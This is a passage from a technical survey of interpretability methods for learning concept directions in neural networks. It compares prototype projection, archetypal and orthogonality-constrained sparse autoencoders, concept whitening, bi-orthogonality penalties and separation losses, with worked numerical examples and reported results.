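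For a fixed set of examples, this loss and the example term reward nearly the same thing. If n vectors of length one have an average pairwise cosine of s, their average cosine with their own centre is √((1 + (n − 1)s)/n), or about √s when n is large. A pairwise average of 0.64 then corresponds to an average of about 0.8 with the centre. The methods differ mainly in which examples they count. BotCL's cut-off is the batch average, so some pictures will nearly always pass it, even if none shows the concept. BotCL also trains the layer that produces the activations, so training could lower the loss by making all activations more alike, although a second loss that keeps the concepts distinct works against this.

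The consistency loss has little reported effect on accuracy, although accuracy is a poor test of a loss meant to make concepts recognizable. When Wang and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses, accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet or on CUB200, a set of bird photographs, except for a slight drop on CUB200 at a weight of zero. Large weights made training fail, and the default weight for the consistency loss is only 0.01.

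A version of Yeh and colleagues' dataset of 15 shapes gives a more direct test. Purity measures whether a concept covers only one shape, and with 15 concepts BotCL scored 0.744 against 0.978 for k-means. BotCL's concepts covered their own shapes more completely, at 0.925 against 0.816. In a user study on the bird photographs, participants named something consistent in a BotCL concept in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 95 per cent for hand-drawn concepts and 21 per cent for random scribbles. The study did not test BotCL without the consistency loss, so the loss may have contributed little to this result.

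### Restricting directions to mixtures of real activations

Neither of these terms limits where a direction can end up. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, built such a limit into sparse autoencoders. If the rows of A are real activations, the dictionary is

D = WA,

where the entries of W are non-negative and each of its rows adds up to 1. Every decoder direction is then a weighted average of real activations. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the activations (3, 4) and (5, 0) give (3.5, 3). The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data. The constraint changes only the decoder, so it works with any type of SAE.

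Fel and colleagues wanted to stop SAEs from learning a different dictionary each time they are trained. They measure the stability between two dictionaries by pairing their vectors one to one to make the average cosine between partners as high as possible, then reporting that average. When they trained a standard SAE four times on activations from the vision model DINOv2, changing only the random seed, stability was about 0.5. They roughly interpret this as half of the concepts surviving and the other half being replaced by unrelated ones. The average would also be 0.5 if every vector had a partner 60 degrees away, which would be worse because no concept would survive intact.

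Archetypal SAEs were about as stable as classical methods such as matrix factorization. A relaxed version, which lets the vectors move slightly outside the hull, also reconstructed activations as well as the best standard SAEs. However, mixing 250 million activations, roughly the number used for DINOv2, into 1,000 directions would take a matrix of 250 billion weights, so users have to mix a smaller set of representative activations.

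Requiring a direction to lie in the hull rules out directions that point away from all the data, but the direction still may not resemble any particular example. The average of 100 equal-length, mutually orthogonal activations lies in the hull but has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them. Requiring stability doesn't rule out such averages either, since a method that always returned the mean of the whole dataset would be perfectly stable.

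### Replacing a direction with a real patch

Projection removes this freedom by moving each vector onto an actual activation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced it for ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares patches of a picture with learned vectors called prototypes. In their main experiment, each of 200 bird species has ten prototypes. After a phase of gradient descent, the method replaces each prototype pⱼ with the nearest patch activation from the training pictures of its species:

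pⱼ ← argmin ‖z − pⱼ‖ over all patches z of that species.

It then refits the last layer and can repeat the cycle. Afterwards, each prototype corresponds exactly to a patch in a training picture, so a user can look at that patch.

A "cluster cost" during gradient descent limits how far projection moves the prototypes. For each training picture, it takes the smallest squared distance between any of the picture's patches and any prototype of the right species. Only the closest prototype counts, so this cost doesn't affect a prototype that is never the closest, and projection may then move that prototype a long way.

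Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If projection moves the prototypes only a little compared with their distance from a picture's patches, and some further conditions hold, the score of the correct class falls by at most

m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, controls how far they may move. With ten prototypes the limit is between 6.9 and 8.1, so the theorem protects a prediction only if the correct class leads by at least 14 or so. This is demanding but not absurd. In the paper's example, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.95 on its own species' head prototype and 1.45 on that of a Brewer's sparrow, and ten such leads would add up to 25. The limit is also pessimistic, because it stays near 6.9 even when the prototypes hardly move.

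ProtoPNet's accuracy on the birds ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes, depending on which network was used. These figures measure the effect of the whole design, not projection alone. Projection takes about as long as a normal pass through one layer. It would also work on directions learned for an already trained network, as long as whatever uses their scores is then refitted.

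Projection does not prevent duplicate prototypes. ProtoPNet pushes prototypes away from patches of other species, but two prototypes of the same species can end up in the same place. For instance, the three prototypes closest to a test picture of a Florida jay all showed wings.

Real patches usually contain several concepts, which is a more basic difficulty. In the earlier example with writing directions s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8), suppose the patch nearest to s₁ is the mixed one, (2.6, 0.8). If training had found s₁ exactly, projection would turn it 17 degrees towards the second concept. Archetypal dictionaries have the same problem when the concepts always occur together, because averaging patches never subtracts the second concept. This is a reason to prefer the relaxed version for such data.

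Some prototypes also match background. To remove these automatically, Chen and colleagues delete any prototype whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. This rule suits prototypes that belong to one class, but it would wrongly delete a shared concept such as grass, which should match pictures of many animals.

### Fixing the direction in advance

In all these methods, a person has to work out afterwards what a direction represents. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead choose a concept and a direction v before training the network, then train it to place labelled examples of the concept near v.

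The network scales every activation z to length one, and its training loss is

L = L_task + λ_sep Ω_sep + Σ_c ℓ_c λ_c Ω_c.

L_task is the loss on the network's ordinary task. For a concept with a single direction, Ω_c = 1 − z · v, which is zero when the activation points exactly along v. The switch ℓ_c is 1 for examples labelled with the concept and 0 for others. For a concept that needs several dimensions, the method reserves a set of coordinates and penalizes the squares of the others. Ω_sep is the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of activations in a batch. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, and one with a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003, so the term spreads out activations that are almost identical and has little effect on the rest.

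The test network was a small autoencoder that compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstructs the colour from them. Fraser and Wielopolski anchored "red" to the first coordinate. They used an average of 83 labels for 96,064 training samples (0.09 per cent), and deliberately made the labels unreliable by labelling pure red only 8 per cent of the time.

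They then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts each activation's component along v while the network runs. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate. The table gives the increase in squared error for red and for cyan, its opposite. Turning red into mid-grey would give an error of 0.25, and turning it into a random colour would give 0.33 on average.

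| Training | Intervention | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | Suppression | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Attraction only | Ablation | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Attraction and repulsion | Suppression | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Attraction and repulsion | Ablation | +0.34 | 0.00 |

Attraction alone put red where it should be, but it did not stop the network from using the first coordinate for cyan too. To reserve the direction for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push all activations off the red axis early in training, before the attraction takes over. The results in the table come from the most selective models among 60 runs per experiment. Across runs, ablation was less dependable than suppression. The fit between a colour's error and its similarity to red had an average R² of 0.86 for ablation (standard deviation 0.15) and 0.95 for suppression (standard deviation 0.02).

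This test doesn't establish that the method needs as few labels as the figure of 0.09 per cent suggests. The training colours came from a grid of only 512, and each appeared about 188 times. That works out to about one label for every six distinct colours, and pure red alone would have received about 15. Language models train on far more varied data, and Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tested the method on one. They also found no fixed weights that worked, so they had to adjust the strength of each term by hand during training. Because the method shapes the network as it learns, it can't help explain a network that has already been trained.

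### When the top examples mislead

Apart from anchoring, these methods rely on a person looking at a direction's highest-scoring examples and recognizing what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and recorded one activation of 768 numbers per sentence. For a given neuron or direction, they then looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences from each source.

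The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly suggested a clear but different concept in each of three sources. Among Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they showed someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four sources.

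Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent for random directions, and 14 per cent for random sentences. A recognizable theme among a direction's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction for that theme.

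Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the shape of the activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction falls in some cluster with a common theme. The four sources also occupy different regions, so each has a different cluster at the far end. Outliers added to the effect. The most unusual 1 per cent of Quora sentences made up 48 per cent of that source's top examples, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them. Some of the illusion also came from the judges, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.

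The example term offers only partial protection. It requires high cosines, not just the highest scores in the dataset, so it rules out directions that point only roughly toward a cluster. But a direction through the middle of a cluster still satisfies it, even if moving along that direction from elsewhere does not add more of the concept. Using such a direction to measure or strengthen the concept in ordinary inputs could give meaningless results.

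One remedy is to look at the whole range of scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by score and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. If a direction represents something related to a word, the word's frequency should rise or fall steadily from group to group. This would happen by chance 1.7 per cent of the time. Within one source, it happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs, so the scores were informative beyond the top ten.

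The other remedy is to repeat the check on several datasets. Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs passed in all four. That is far more than chance would produce if the datasets were independent, so BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning. But most patterns found in a single dataset did not carry over to the others. The words that passed most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she". Word counts would also miss a concept that people express in many ways.

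### Checking that a score rests on the right evidence

Labels reduce the guesswork about what a direction means, but a direction trained on them can still respond to the wrong thing. If tails always appear with branches, a detector for branches will score well on the concept "tail". *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stud
ies this problem in concept bottleneck models, classifiers that score a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. It compares twelve existing models with a new one, EA-CBM, on six image datasets in which people or rendering software had marked where each concept appears.

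EA-CBM has one direction w per concept. It takes the dot product of w with the activation at each position of a 16 by 16 grid, adds a constant, and averages the results to get the concept's score. Besides the usual losses for concepts and classes, training uses three losses based on the marked regions. The matching loss averages the activations in a region to get a vector r, and compares r with every concept's direction:

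L_match = −log [exp(cos(r, w_c)/0.12) / Σ_d exp(cos(r, w_d)/0.12)].

This loss ties each direction to labeled examples and also separates the concepts, because it is low only if the region is closer to its own concept's direction than to the others. With two concepts and cosines of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.17. A grounding loss rewards high values inside the region and low values outside it. A perturbation loss requires blurring the region to lower the concept's score more than blurring another part of the same object does.

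The table compares three versions on household objects (the PACO-LVIS dataset) and on birds. Concept accuracy is mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank pictures with a concept above those without it. "Right location" is the share of cases in which a window around the peak of the evidence touches the marked region or, for birds, contains the marked point. "Right dependence" is the share of cases in which removing the marked region lowers the score more than removing a similar area elsewhere on the object. Chance would give about 50 per cent.

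| Dataset | Region losses used | Concept accuracy | Right location (%) | Right dependence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | None | 88.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 |
| Objects | Matching and grounding | 87.9 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Objects | All three | 88.5 | 83.6 | 78.2 |
| Birds | None | 32.8 | 17.8 | 66.3 |
| Birds | Matching and grounding | 32.1 | 98.2 | 66.6 |
| Birds | All three | 32.0 | 98.4 | 96.1 |

Concept accuracy hardly differs between the versions, so it doesn't show whether a detector's activation peaks in the right place. Even a peak in the right place doesn't show that the score depends on what is there. On the birds, matching and grounding raised the location score by 80 points but left dependence almost unchanged. An activation at one grid position can carry information from the rest of the picture, so a heat map or cropped patch may show a wing even though the score comes from something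 else.

ProtoCBM scores concepts by their similarity to learned local prototypes, an approach similar to ProtoPNet's, but this didn't solve the problem. It had the right location in only 32.7 per cent of cases on the household objects, the second-lowest result of the twelve existing models.

Yan and colleagues trained their model on almost the same properties they then measured, which gives it an advantage. The location test is also lenient. Its window is 90 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture and covers 16 per cent of the area, so a peak beside a small part still counts as a hit. The dependence test is stronger evidence because it removes regions by filling them with an average colour, which is not how they were removed in training.

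The method requires people to mark regions in the training pictures, but marking a few pictures may be enough. With marks on 5 per cent of the training pictures, or 200 pictures for the birds, the right-location score on the birds rose from 17.8 to 81.7 per cent. The approach also works on a network that can't be retrained. When Yan and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained only the concept directions and the classifier, location scores stayed within 3.9 points of the full model's on every dataset. Concept accuracy fell more, from 88.5 to 82.7 per cent on the household objects and from 99.4 to 63.4 per cent on a set of artificial birds, whose concepts are variants of the same body part, such as four types of beak.

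## Choosing a penalty that keeps directions apart

Several directions can end up matching the same patches, even when each is tied to real examples. The separation penalty is meant to prevent this. Formulas for the penalty differ in how they treat near-copies, opposite directions and sets with more directions than dimensions. The average cosine is the simplest formula and one of the least reliable.

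### The average cosine

Yeh and colleagues penalize the average cosine between pairs of directions. They do not discuss which sets of directions minimize it, but a little algebra gives the answer. Let S be the sum of m directions of length one. Multiplying out S · S gives m ones, from each direction's product with itself, plus the cosines of all ordered pairs. Therefore

average cosine = (‖S‖² − m) / (m(m − 1)).

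The penalty depends only on the length of the directions' sum. For m directions, it reaches its minimum of −1/(m − 1) whenever they sum to zero. For example, two copies of a vector v and two copies of −v sum to zero, so their penalty is −1/3. Four directions at right angles to each other get a worse penalty of 0, even though they could represent four concepts and the first set covers only one axis.

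The formula also shows that during training, the penalty pushes every direction away from the sum of the whole set, so it mainly removes what all the directions have in common. Two near-copies receive almost the same push and stay close together. If the directions already add up to zero, there is no push, even if some of them are exact copies.

In practice, the example term discourages such solutions. Many layers output only non-negative numbers, so if v is close to some patches, −v cannot be close to any. If the directions are also non-negative, for instance because they are mixtures of such activations, no cosine can be negative, and the penalty reaches its minimum of 0 only when all directions are at right angles. But the objective of Yeh and colleagues allows directions to have negative entries even when activations cannot.

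An invented case shows that the example term may be too weak to stop this. Four patches, (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0.28, 0.96) and (0, 1), lie in a plane at 0, 16.26, 73.74 and 90 degrees. Two directions should represent the two pairs, with K = 2 and both weights at 0.1. Directions at 0 and 90 degrees have an average cosine of 0.98 with their nearest patches and a cosine of 0 with each other, so R = 0.098. Directions at −35 and 125 degrees have an average cosine of only 0.72 with their nearest patches, but their cosine with each other is −0.94, so R rises to 0.072 + 0.094 = 0.166.

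This pair of directions has the highest possible score, but each direction lies 35 degrees from the closest patch. The one at −35 degrees is (0.82, −0.57), so adding it to an activation would strengthen one concept and weaken the other. The completeness term would not correct this, because the two directions still separate the lower pair of patches from the upper pair. Reducing the weight to λ₂ = 0.007 would correct it, because the best directions then lie at exactly 0 and 90 degrees. Any larger weight pushes them outwards.

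Spreading m directions beyond right angles improves the objective by at most λ₂/(m − 1), so the possible gain shrinks as the set grows. It is a third of λ₂ for four directions, as in the film-review experiment, but 1.4 per cent of λ₂ for 70. With many directions, the penalty is instead too weak to prevent copies, as with the animal photographs. If one of 70 directions at right angles moves onto another, the average cosine rises by only 0.0004. With equal weights, the move improves the objective if the direction's average cosine with its own nearest patches rises by 0.03.

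### Squared cosines and highest cosines

Squaring the cosines before averaging them removes the reward for opposite directions. Let G be the matrix of cosines between all directions, with ones on the diagonal. The sum of the squared off-diagonal entries is ‖G − I‖², the squared distance between G and the identity matrix. This sum is zero only if every pair of directions is at right angles. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the average cosine with the average squared cosine moves the best directions to 0.9 and 89.1 degrees, with the weights unchanged. Researchers have also tested this penalty on labelled attributes of faces.

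Squaring the cosine puts more weight on the closest pairs, since a small reduction in a cosine of 0.9 lowers the penalty about nine times as much as the same reduction in a cosine of 0.1. But it also penalizes opposite directions as if they were copies. In a sentiment classifier, praise and criticism may well point in opposite directions, and a squared penalty would push them towards a right angle. Setting negative cosines to zero before squaring avoids this.

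Another option is to penalize only each direction's closest neighbour:

(1/m) Σₖ max_{j≠k} cⱼ · cₖ.

OrtSAE, a sparse autoencoder for language models, builds on this idea. The table compares the three penalties on sets of four directions.

| Four directions | Average cosine | Average squared cosine | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies of v, two of −v | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |
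| Two copies, the rest at right angles | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Every pair at a cosine of 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Two copies each of two directions at right angles | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| At 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees in a plane | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The average cosine can give the same score to a set with one exact duplicate and a set whose members all overlap slightly. The average squared cosine gives these sets different scores, but it gives two pairs of copies the same score as four directions spread evenly over a plane. Only the highest cosine gives different scores in both comparisons.

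The highest-cosine penalty also remains strong in large sets. When one of 70 orthogonal directions moves onto another, the penalty rises by 2/70, or 0.029, which is 69 times the rise in the average cosine between directions. With equal weights, the example term could offset this only if the direction's average cosine with its patches rose by 2, which is impossible when those cosines lie between 0 and 1.

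This penalty has weaknesses of its own. With only two directions, it equals the average cosine and so has the same flaw, unless negative values count as zero. Each direction is pushed away from just one neighbour at a time, and that neighbour can change from step to step. A smoother alternative is to average the cosines while giving the large ones more weight. Doumanoglou and colleagues use such an average for another purpose, to find the largest of several clusters:

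Σ ζ^(ν+1) / Σ ζ^ν,

where the ζ are non-negative numbers and a larger ν brings the result closer to the maximum. For cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.4, while this formula with ν = 2 gives 0.86.

None of these penalties can separate two identical directions, because both receive the same gradient. Someone has to delete one of them or replace it with a new vector.

### More directions than dimensions

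A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles. Sparse autoencoders usually learn many more, so some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum. The matrix G has m ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal, which gives d × (m/d)² = m²/d. This sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of G, of which the diagonal contributes m. Spreading the rest over the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries gives

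average squared cosine ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

For three directions in a plane, the limit is 1/4. Directions 120 degrees apart reach it, because each pair has a cosine of −0.5.

Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, has activations of 2,304 numbers. For a dictionary of 65,536 vectors in this model, the average squared cosine cannot fall below about 0.000419. Random vectors already average 1/2,304, or 0.000434, so even the best possible arrangement would lower the average by only 3.5 per cent. A penalty on the average can still help if training has made the vectors overlap more than random ones, but it can do little more than bring the overlap back down to the random level.

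The average squared cosine also barely changes when a few directions are duplicated. The dictionary has about 2.1 billion pairs, so a thousand exact duplicates would raise the average by only about 0.1 per cent. They would be obvious from the highest cosines, because exact duplicates have a cosine of 1, while the closest pair among the same number of random vectors of the same dimension would have a cosine of only about 0.13. A useful penalty for a large dictionary therefore has to concentrate on close neighbours. Finding them takes a lot of computation, since the full matrix of cosines has 4.3 billion entries.

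### Penalizing overlap between activations

Distinct vectors do not guarantee distinct concepts. Suppose the second and third numbers are equal in every activation in a dataset. The directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, so all the penalties above are zero for this pair. Yet each patch gets the same score on both directions, so nobody could use the examples to tell the concepts apart.

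BotCL, the image classifier of Wang and colleagues, avoids this by comparing activations. For each concept κ, it adds up the attention-weighted vectors that its consistency loss compares, to get a vector v̄_κ. The mutual-distinctiveness loss is the average cosine between these sums:

l_dis = Σ_{κ≠κ′} cos(v̄_κ, v̄_κ′) / (k(k − 1)).

If two concepts attend to the same regions, their sums point in the same direction and the loss is high, no matter how different the concepts' own vectors are. Moving a vector into an empty part of the space cannot by itself lower the loss.

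However, a region can show two concepts at once, such as a wing and its stripes, and two detectors that correctly respond to it would then count as duplicates. The loss is also a signed average, so it has the same flaw as the average cosine wherever activations can be negative. BotCL trains the layer that produces the activations, so it could lower the loss by moving some of them to opposite sides of the space.

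The measured benefit is modest. On the synthetic shapes, Wang and colleagues scored how much the concepts differ in the shapes they cover (higher is better). With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.452, compared with 0.286 for PCA and 0.272 for k-means. With five, it scored 0.281, slightly below PCA's 0.298. These scores reflect BotCL as a whole, including a loss that gives pictures of the same class similar concept scores.

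The user study also measured how much the phrases that participants chose for different concepts overlapped. For handwritten digits, the overlap was 0.199 for BotCL, 0.071 for hand-drawn concepts and 0.438 for random scribbles. For birds, it was 0.549 for BotCL and 0.574 for scribbles. Even the hand-drawn bird concepts scored 0.512, so the measure could hardly have shown a large improvement for birds.

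### Orthogonality by construction

A network can also have a layer that keeps the concept directions exactly orthogonal. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replaced one of an image classifier's normalization layers with such a layer.

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of how activations differ when they all lie far from the origin. For example, the activations (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995, but subtracting their average, (10.5, 10.5), leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), whose cosine is −1. Even centred activations can form a long, narrow cloud in which unrelated concepts point in similar directions.

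Whitening removes both effects. It replaces an activation z with W(z − μ), where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and W is a matrix satisfying WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Afterwards, every coordinate has a variance of one and no two coordinates are correlated. Rotating the space preserves these properties, so the method can use a rotation to line up the axes with concepts.

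The method needs a set of labelled examples for each concept. It looks for an orthogonal matrix Q that maximizes the sum, over all concepts, of the average score of concept j's examples along column qⱼ. Training updates the network on ordinary batches with Q fixed, then uses the concept examples to update Q after every 20 batches. The Q update uses the Cayley transform, which keeps Q orthogonal, so the axes stay at right angles throughout training and there is no penalty weight to choose.

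Accuracy changed little. Chen and colleagues tested four pretrained networks on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, and trained each for one more pass over the data. The largest drop was from 54.5 to 53.9 per cent, and two networks improved slightly. These runs each used only three concepts, but further tests with other numbers gave similar accuracy.

One test of separation used seven concepts and compared the activations of pictures showing different concepts. The average cosine similarity was 0.05 with whitening and about 0.74 in the standard network. It was also about 0.74 in a network with an added loss that trained its axes to classify the same concepts, so good classification does not make concepts orthogonal.

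The drop from 0.74 to 0.05 overstates the improvement, because whitening also makes the representations of pictures of the same concept less similar. A fairer measure is the similarity between concepts divided by the similarity within them. Chen and colleagues found that this ratio averaged 0.94 without whitening and 0.35 with it, which is still a clear gain. Together with the cosines, these ratios imply that the similarity within a concept fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.14.

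Orthogonal axes do not always match the concepts they are named after. When the researchers put the module in the second layer of ResNet18, the pictures that scored highest for "airplane" mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. A blue bed ranked higher on this axis than on the "bed" axis. The second layer was probably too simple to represent airplanes. In the sixteenth layer, the top pictures showed the right objects.

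Doumanoglou and colleagues provide evidence that orthogonal directions can also represent the same concept. They labelled each direction in ResNet18 with the annotated concept that best overlapped the image regions where the direction scored highly. Of 512 PCA directions, 180 matched a concept, but they had only 63 different labels between them. The layer's 512 neurons, which are also orthogonal, had 414 matches and 204 labels. Their own method, which does not force directions to be orthogonal, had 407 matches and 269 labels. The PCA result may partly reflect a looser cut-off, which counted the top 20 per cent of patches as showing the concept, compared with 0.5 per cent for neurons, so the comparison between their method and the neurons is more informative.

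Whitening also makes scores less accurate when concepts occur together, because it forces the scores on different axes to be uncorrelated. If the true amounts of two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, two uncorrelated scores can have an average correlation of at most 0.85 with the amounts they measure. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 0.95. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strong for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest, but did not test, grouping related concepts into topics, allowing correlations within a topic and requiring only the topics to be orthogonal to each other.

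### Pairing reading and writing directions

Whitening makes the concept axes orthogonal in the new coordinates, but not in the original ones. In the original coordinates, the reading direction Wᵀqⱼ gives the score for concept j, and adding the writing direction W⁻¹qⱼ raises that score by one without changing the others. Suppose whitening halves the second coordinate, and the concept axes are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The reading directions are then (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.6, 0.4), and the writing directions are (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.6, 1.6). The writing directions have a cosine of 0.58, but each concept's reading direction is orthogonal to the other's writing direction, since 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0 and −0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.

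This property is called bi-orthogonality, and a penalty can encourage it without whitening. It is often closer to what a user wants than orthogonality within one set of vectors, because it allows concepts to overlap as long as measuring one does not pick up the other. Rescaling the coordinates can change the cosine between two writing directions, but it preserves bi-orthogonality if the reading directions change to match.

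Doumanoglou and colleagues use the loss

L = √( average over i, j of [(1 − δᵢⱼ) w̄ᵢ · s̄ⱼ]² ),

where w̄ᵢ and s̄ⱼ are reading and writing directions scaled to length one, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The earlier writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with reading directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), give a loss of zero, although the writing directions have a cosine of 0.6. Using the writing directions themselves as detectors would give a loss of 0.42.

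The method learns reading directions by grouping patches so that each belongs to few groups. It then estimates each writing direction from how activations change as the reading score rises:

sᵢ = cov(x, zᵢ) / var(zᵢ),

where x is the activation and zᵢ = wᵢ · x. It uses only patches in which the detector finds the concept. In a full dataset, patches with a car tend not to show a tree, so the estimated direction for "car" would also contain some "less tree".

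In a test on artificial data with three concepts in eight dimensions, the detectors found every patch that showed a concept and made no false detections, with or without the loss. But the loss reduced the error in the measured amounts from 0.31 to 0.06, on a scale of 0 to 5. The estimated writing directions matched the true ones perfectly with the loss and less well without it. A reading direction can therefore detect a concept perfectly without measuring it accurately or leading to the right writing direction.

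The loss made less difference in real networks, where it was already low without being minimized. To check the writing directions, Doumanoglou and colleagues altered pictures step by step to raise a concept's reading score, and recorded how the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90 per cent of the writing directions had a cosine above 0.7 with this movement, whether or not training had included the loss. The researchers suggest the loss was already low because most vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles. As with cosines, a low average over hundreds of directions does not rule out a few bad pairs.

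An earlier version of the method required reading directions to be orthogonal. Dropping this requirement reduced redundancy, but the requirement had also kept directions from collapsing onto each other and groups from absorbing every patch, so the researchers had to add other losses to prevent these problems. Several of these losses worked against each other, which made good weights hard to find. The researchers therefore set a maximum value for most of the losses, including the one for bi-orthogonality, and let the training procedure adjust the weights. This approach would suit other separation penalties too, since choosing an acceptable amount of overlap is easier than guessing a weight.

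Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, apply bi-orthogonality to language models. Their autoencoder has general features, such as "marriage", each with a small autoencoder of its own for specific cases, such as "divorce" or "engagement". If E is the encoder matrix and D the decoder matrix of the general features, entry (i, j) of ED is the product of feature i's reading direction and feature j's writing direction. The penalty is

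‖ED − diag(ED)‖ / (m² − m).

When it is zero, running the encoder on the autoencoder's own output would not mix up the general features.

The limit on dimensions also applies to bi-orthogonality. If each reading direction has a product of 1 with its own writing direction, its average squared product with the others cannot fall below the Welch bound. The penalty's weight should take the size of the dictionary into account, because the formula divides an unsquared norm by the number of ordered pairs. With 16,384 features and typical off-diagonal products of 0.02, the penalty is about 0.000001. Muchane and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, a weight that may not suit a dictionary of another size.

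The penalty was meant to stop several features from representing the same concept, but it is unclear whether it does. It did help with dead features, which are never active and so waste part of the dictionary. Well under 1 per cent of features stayed inactive over a million words or word pieces. This is about as good as the result with the standard remedy, an extra loss designed to prevent dead features.

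The complete autoencoder was less redundant across languages than a standard one. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features at the end of each version. On a scale from 0 for identical sets to 16 for no overlap, English and French differed by 8.4 with the complete autoencoder and 9.8 with the standard one. But the two autoencoders differ in both architecture and penalty, so the improvement may have come from the hierarchy.

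The only direct test of the penalty was a comparison by eye. Muchane and colleagues trained small versions on the vectors that Gemma 2-2B uses to choose its next word, then examined the features for words such as "Queen" and "Chicago". Leaving out the penalty made no obvious difference. All these versions used whitened vectors, which may have left little for the penalty to correct. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning, so in this experiment whitening mattered far more than the penalty.

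## Deciding whether the concepts are independent

A separation penalty improves a set of directions only if the concepts are independent in the sense that the penalty assumes. "Independent" can refer to how often concepts occur together, to the angle between their directions, or to what happens to the other concepts when someone changes one of them.

### Three kinds of independence

Two concepts occur independently if the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Their directions are orthogonal if their vectors are at right angles. They are independently controllable if someone can change one in the network without changing the other.

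Concepts that occur independently don't necessarily have orthogonal directions. In Yeh and colleagues' synthetic images, each shape appears independently of the others. A network could still represent two of the shapes with directions that have a cosine of 0.6, like the pair in the earlier example, and recover both exactly.

Orthogonal directions don't guarantee that you can control the concepts independently. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) compared 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, each a change such as male to female. The direction from English to French had a low cosine similarity with the direction from French to German. But nobody can vary these two concepts independently, because both depend on which language a word is in.

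Two concepts can be controlled independently even if they are correlated in a dataset. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of language and gender, so a writer can change either one alone. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, language and gender would still be correlated.

The methods described so far rely on different kinds of independence. Whitening suits concepts that occur independently, and cosine penalties suit concepts whose directions are orthogonal. A bi-orthogonality penalty aims to make concepts independently controllable, which matters most to someone who wants to strengthen or remove a concept without side effects.

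### A model with two concepts

A small model shows how correlated data can make distinct concepts look alike. The calculation comes from no published paper, but it takes only a few lines to check. Let each activation be

x = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + noise,

where v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal vectors of length one. The label t₁ is +1 if the first concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and t₂ does the same for the second. Each concept is present in half of the examples, the labels have correlation r, and the noise is unrelated to them. At r = 0.5, both concepts are present in 37.5 per cent of examples, both are absent in another 37.5 per cent, and each occurs alone in 12.5 per cent.

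Suppose an analyst fits the first concept alone, by taking half the difference between the average activations with and without it. Among examples with the first concept, the average of t₂ is r, and among those without it, −r. The result is therefore v₁ + r v₂. Fitting the second concept alone gives v₂ + r v₁. The dot product of these two vectors is 2r and each has a squared length of 1 + r², so

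cosine = 2r / (1 + r²).

| Correlation r | Examples where the labels agree | Cosine between the separate fits | Examples needed for a joint fit, relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.98 | 2.8 |
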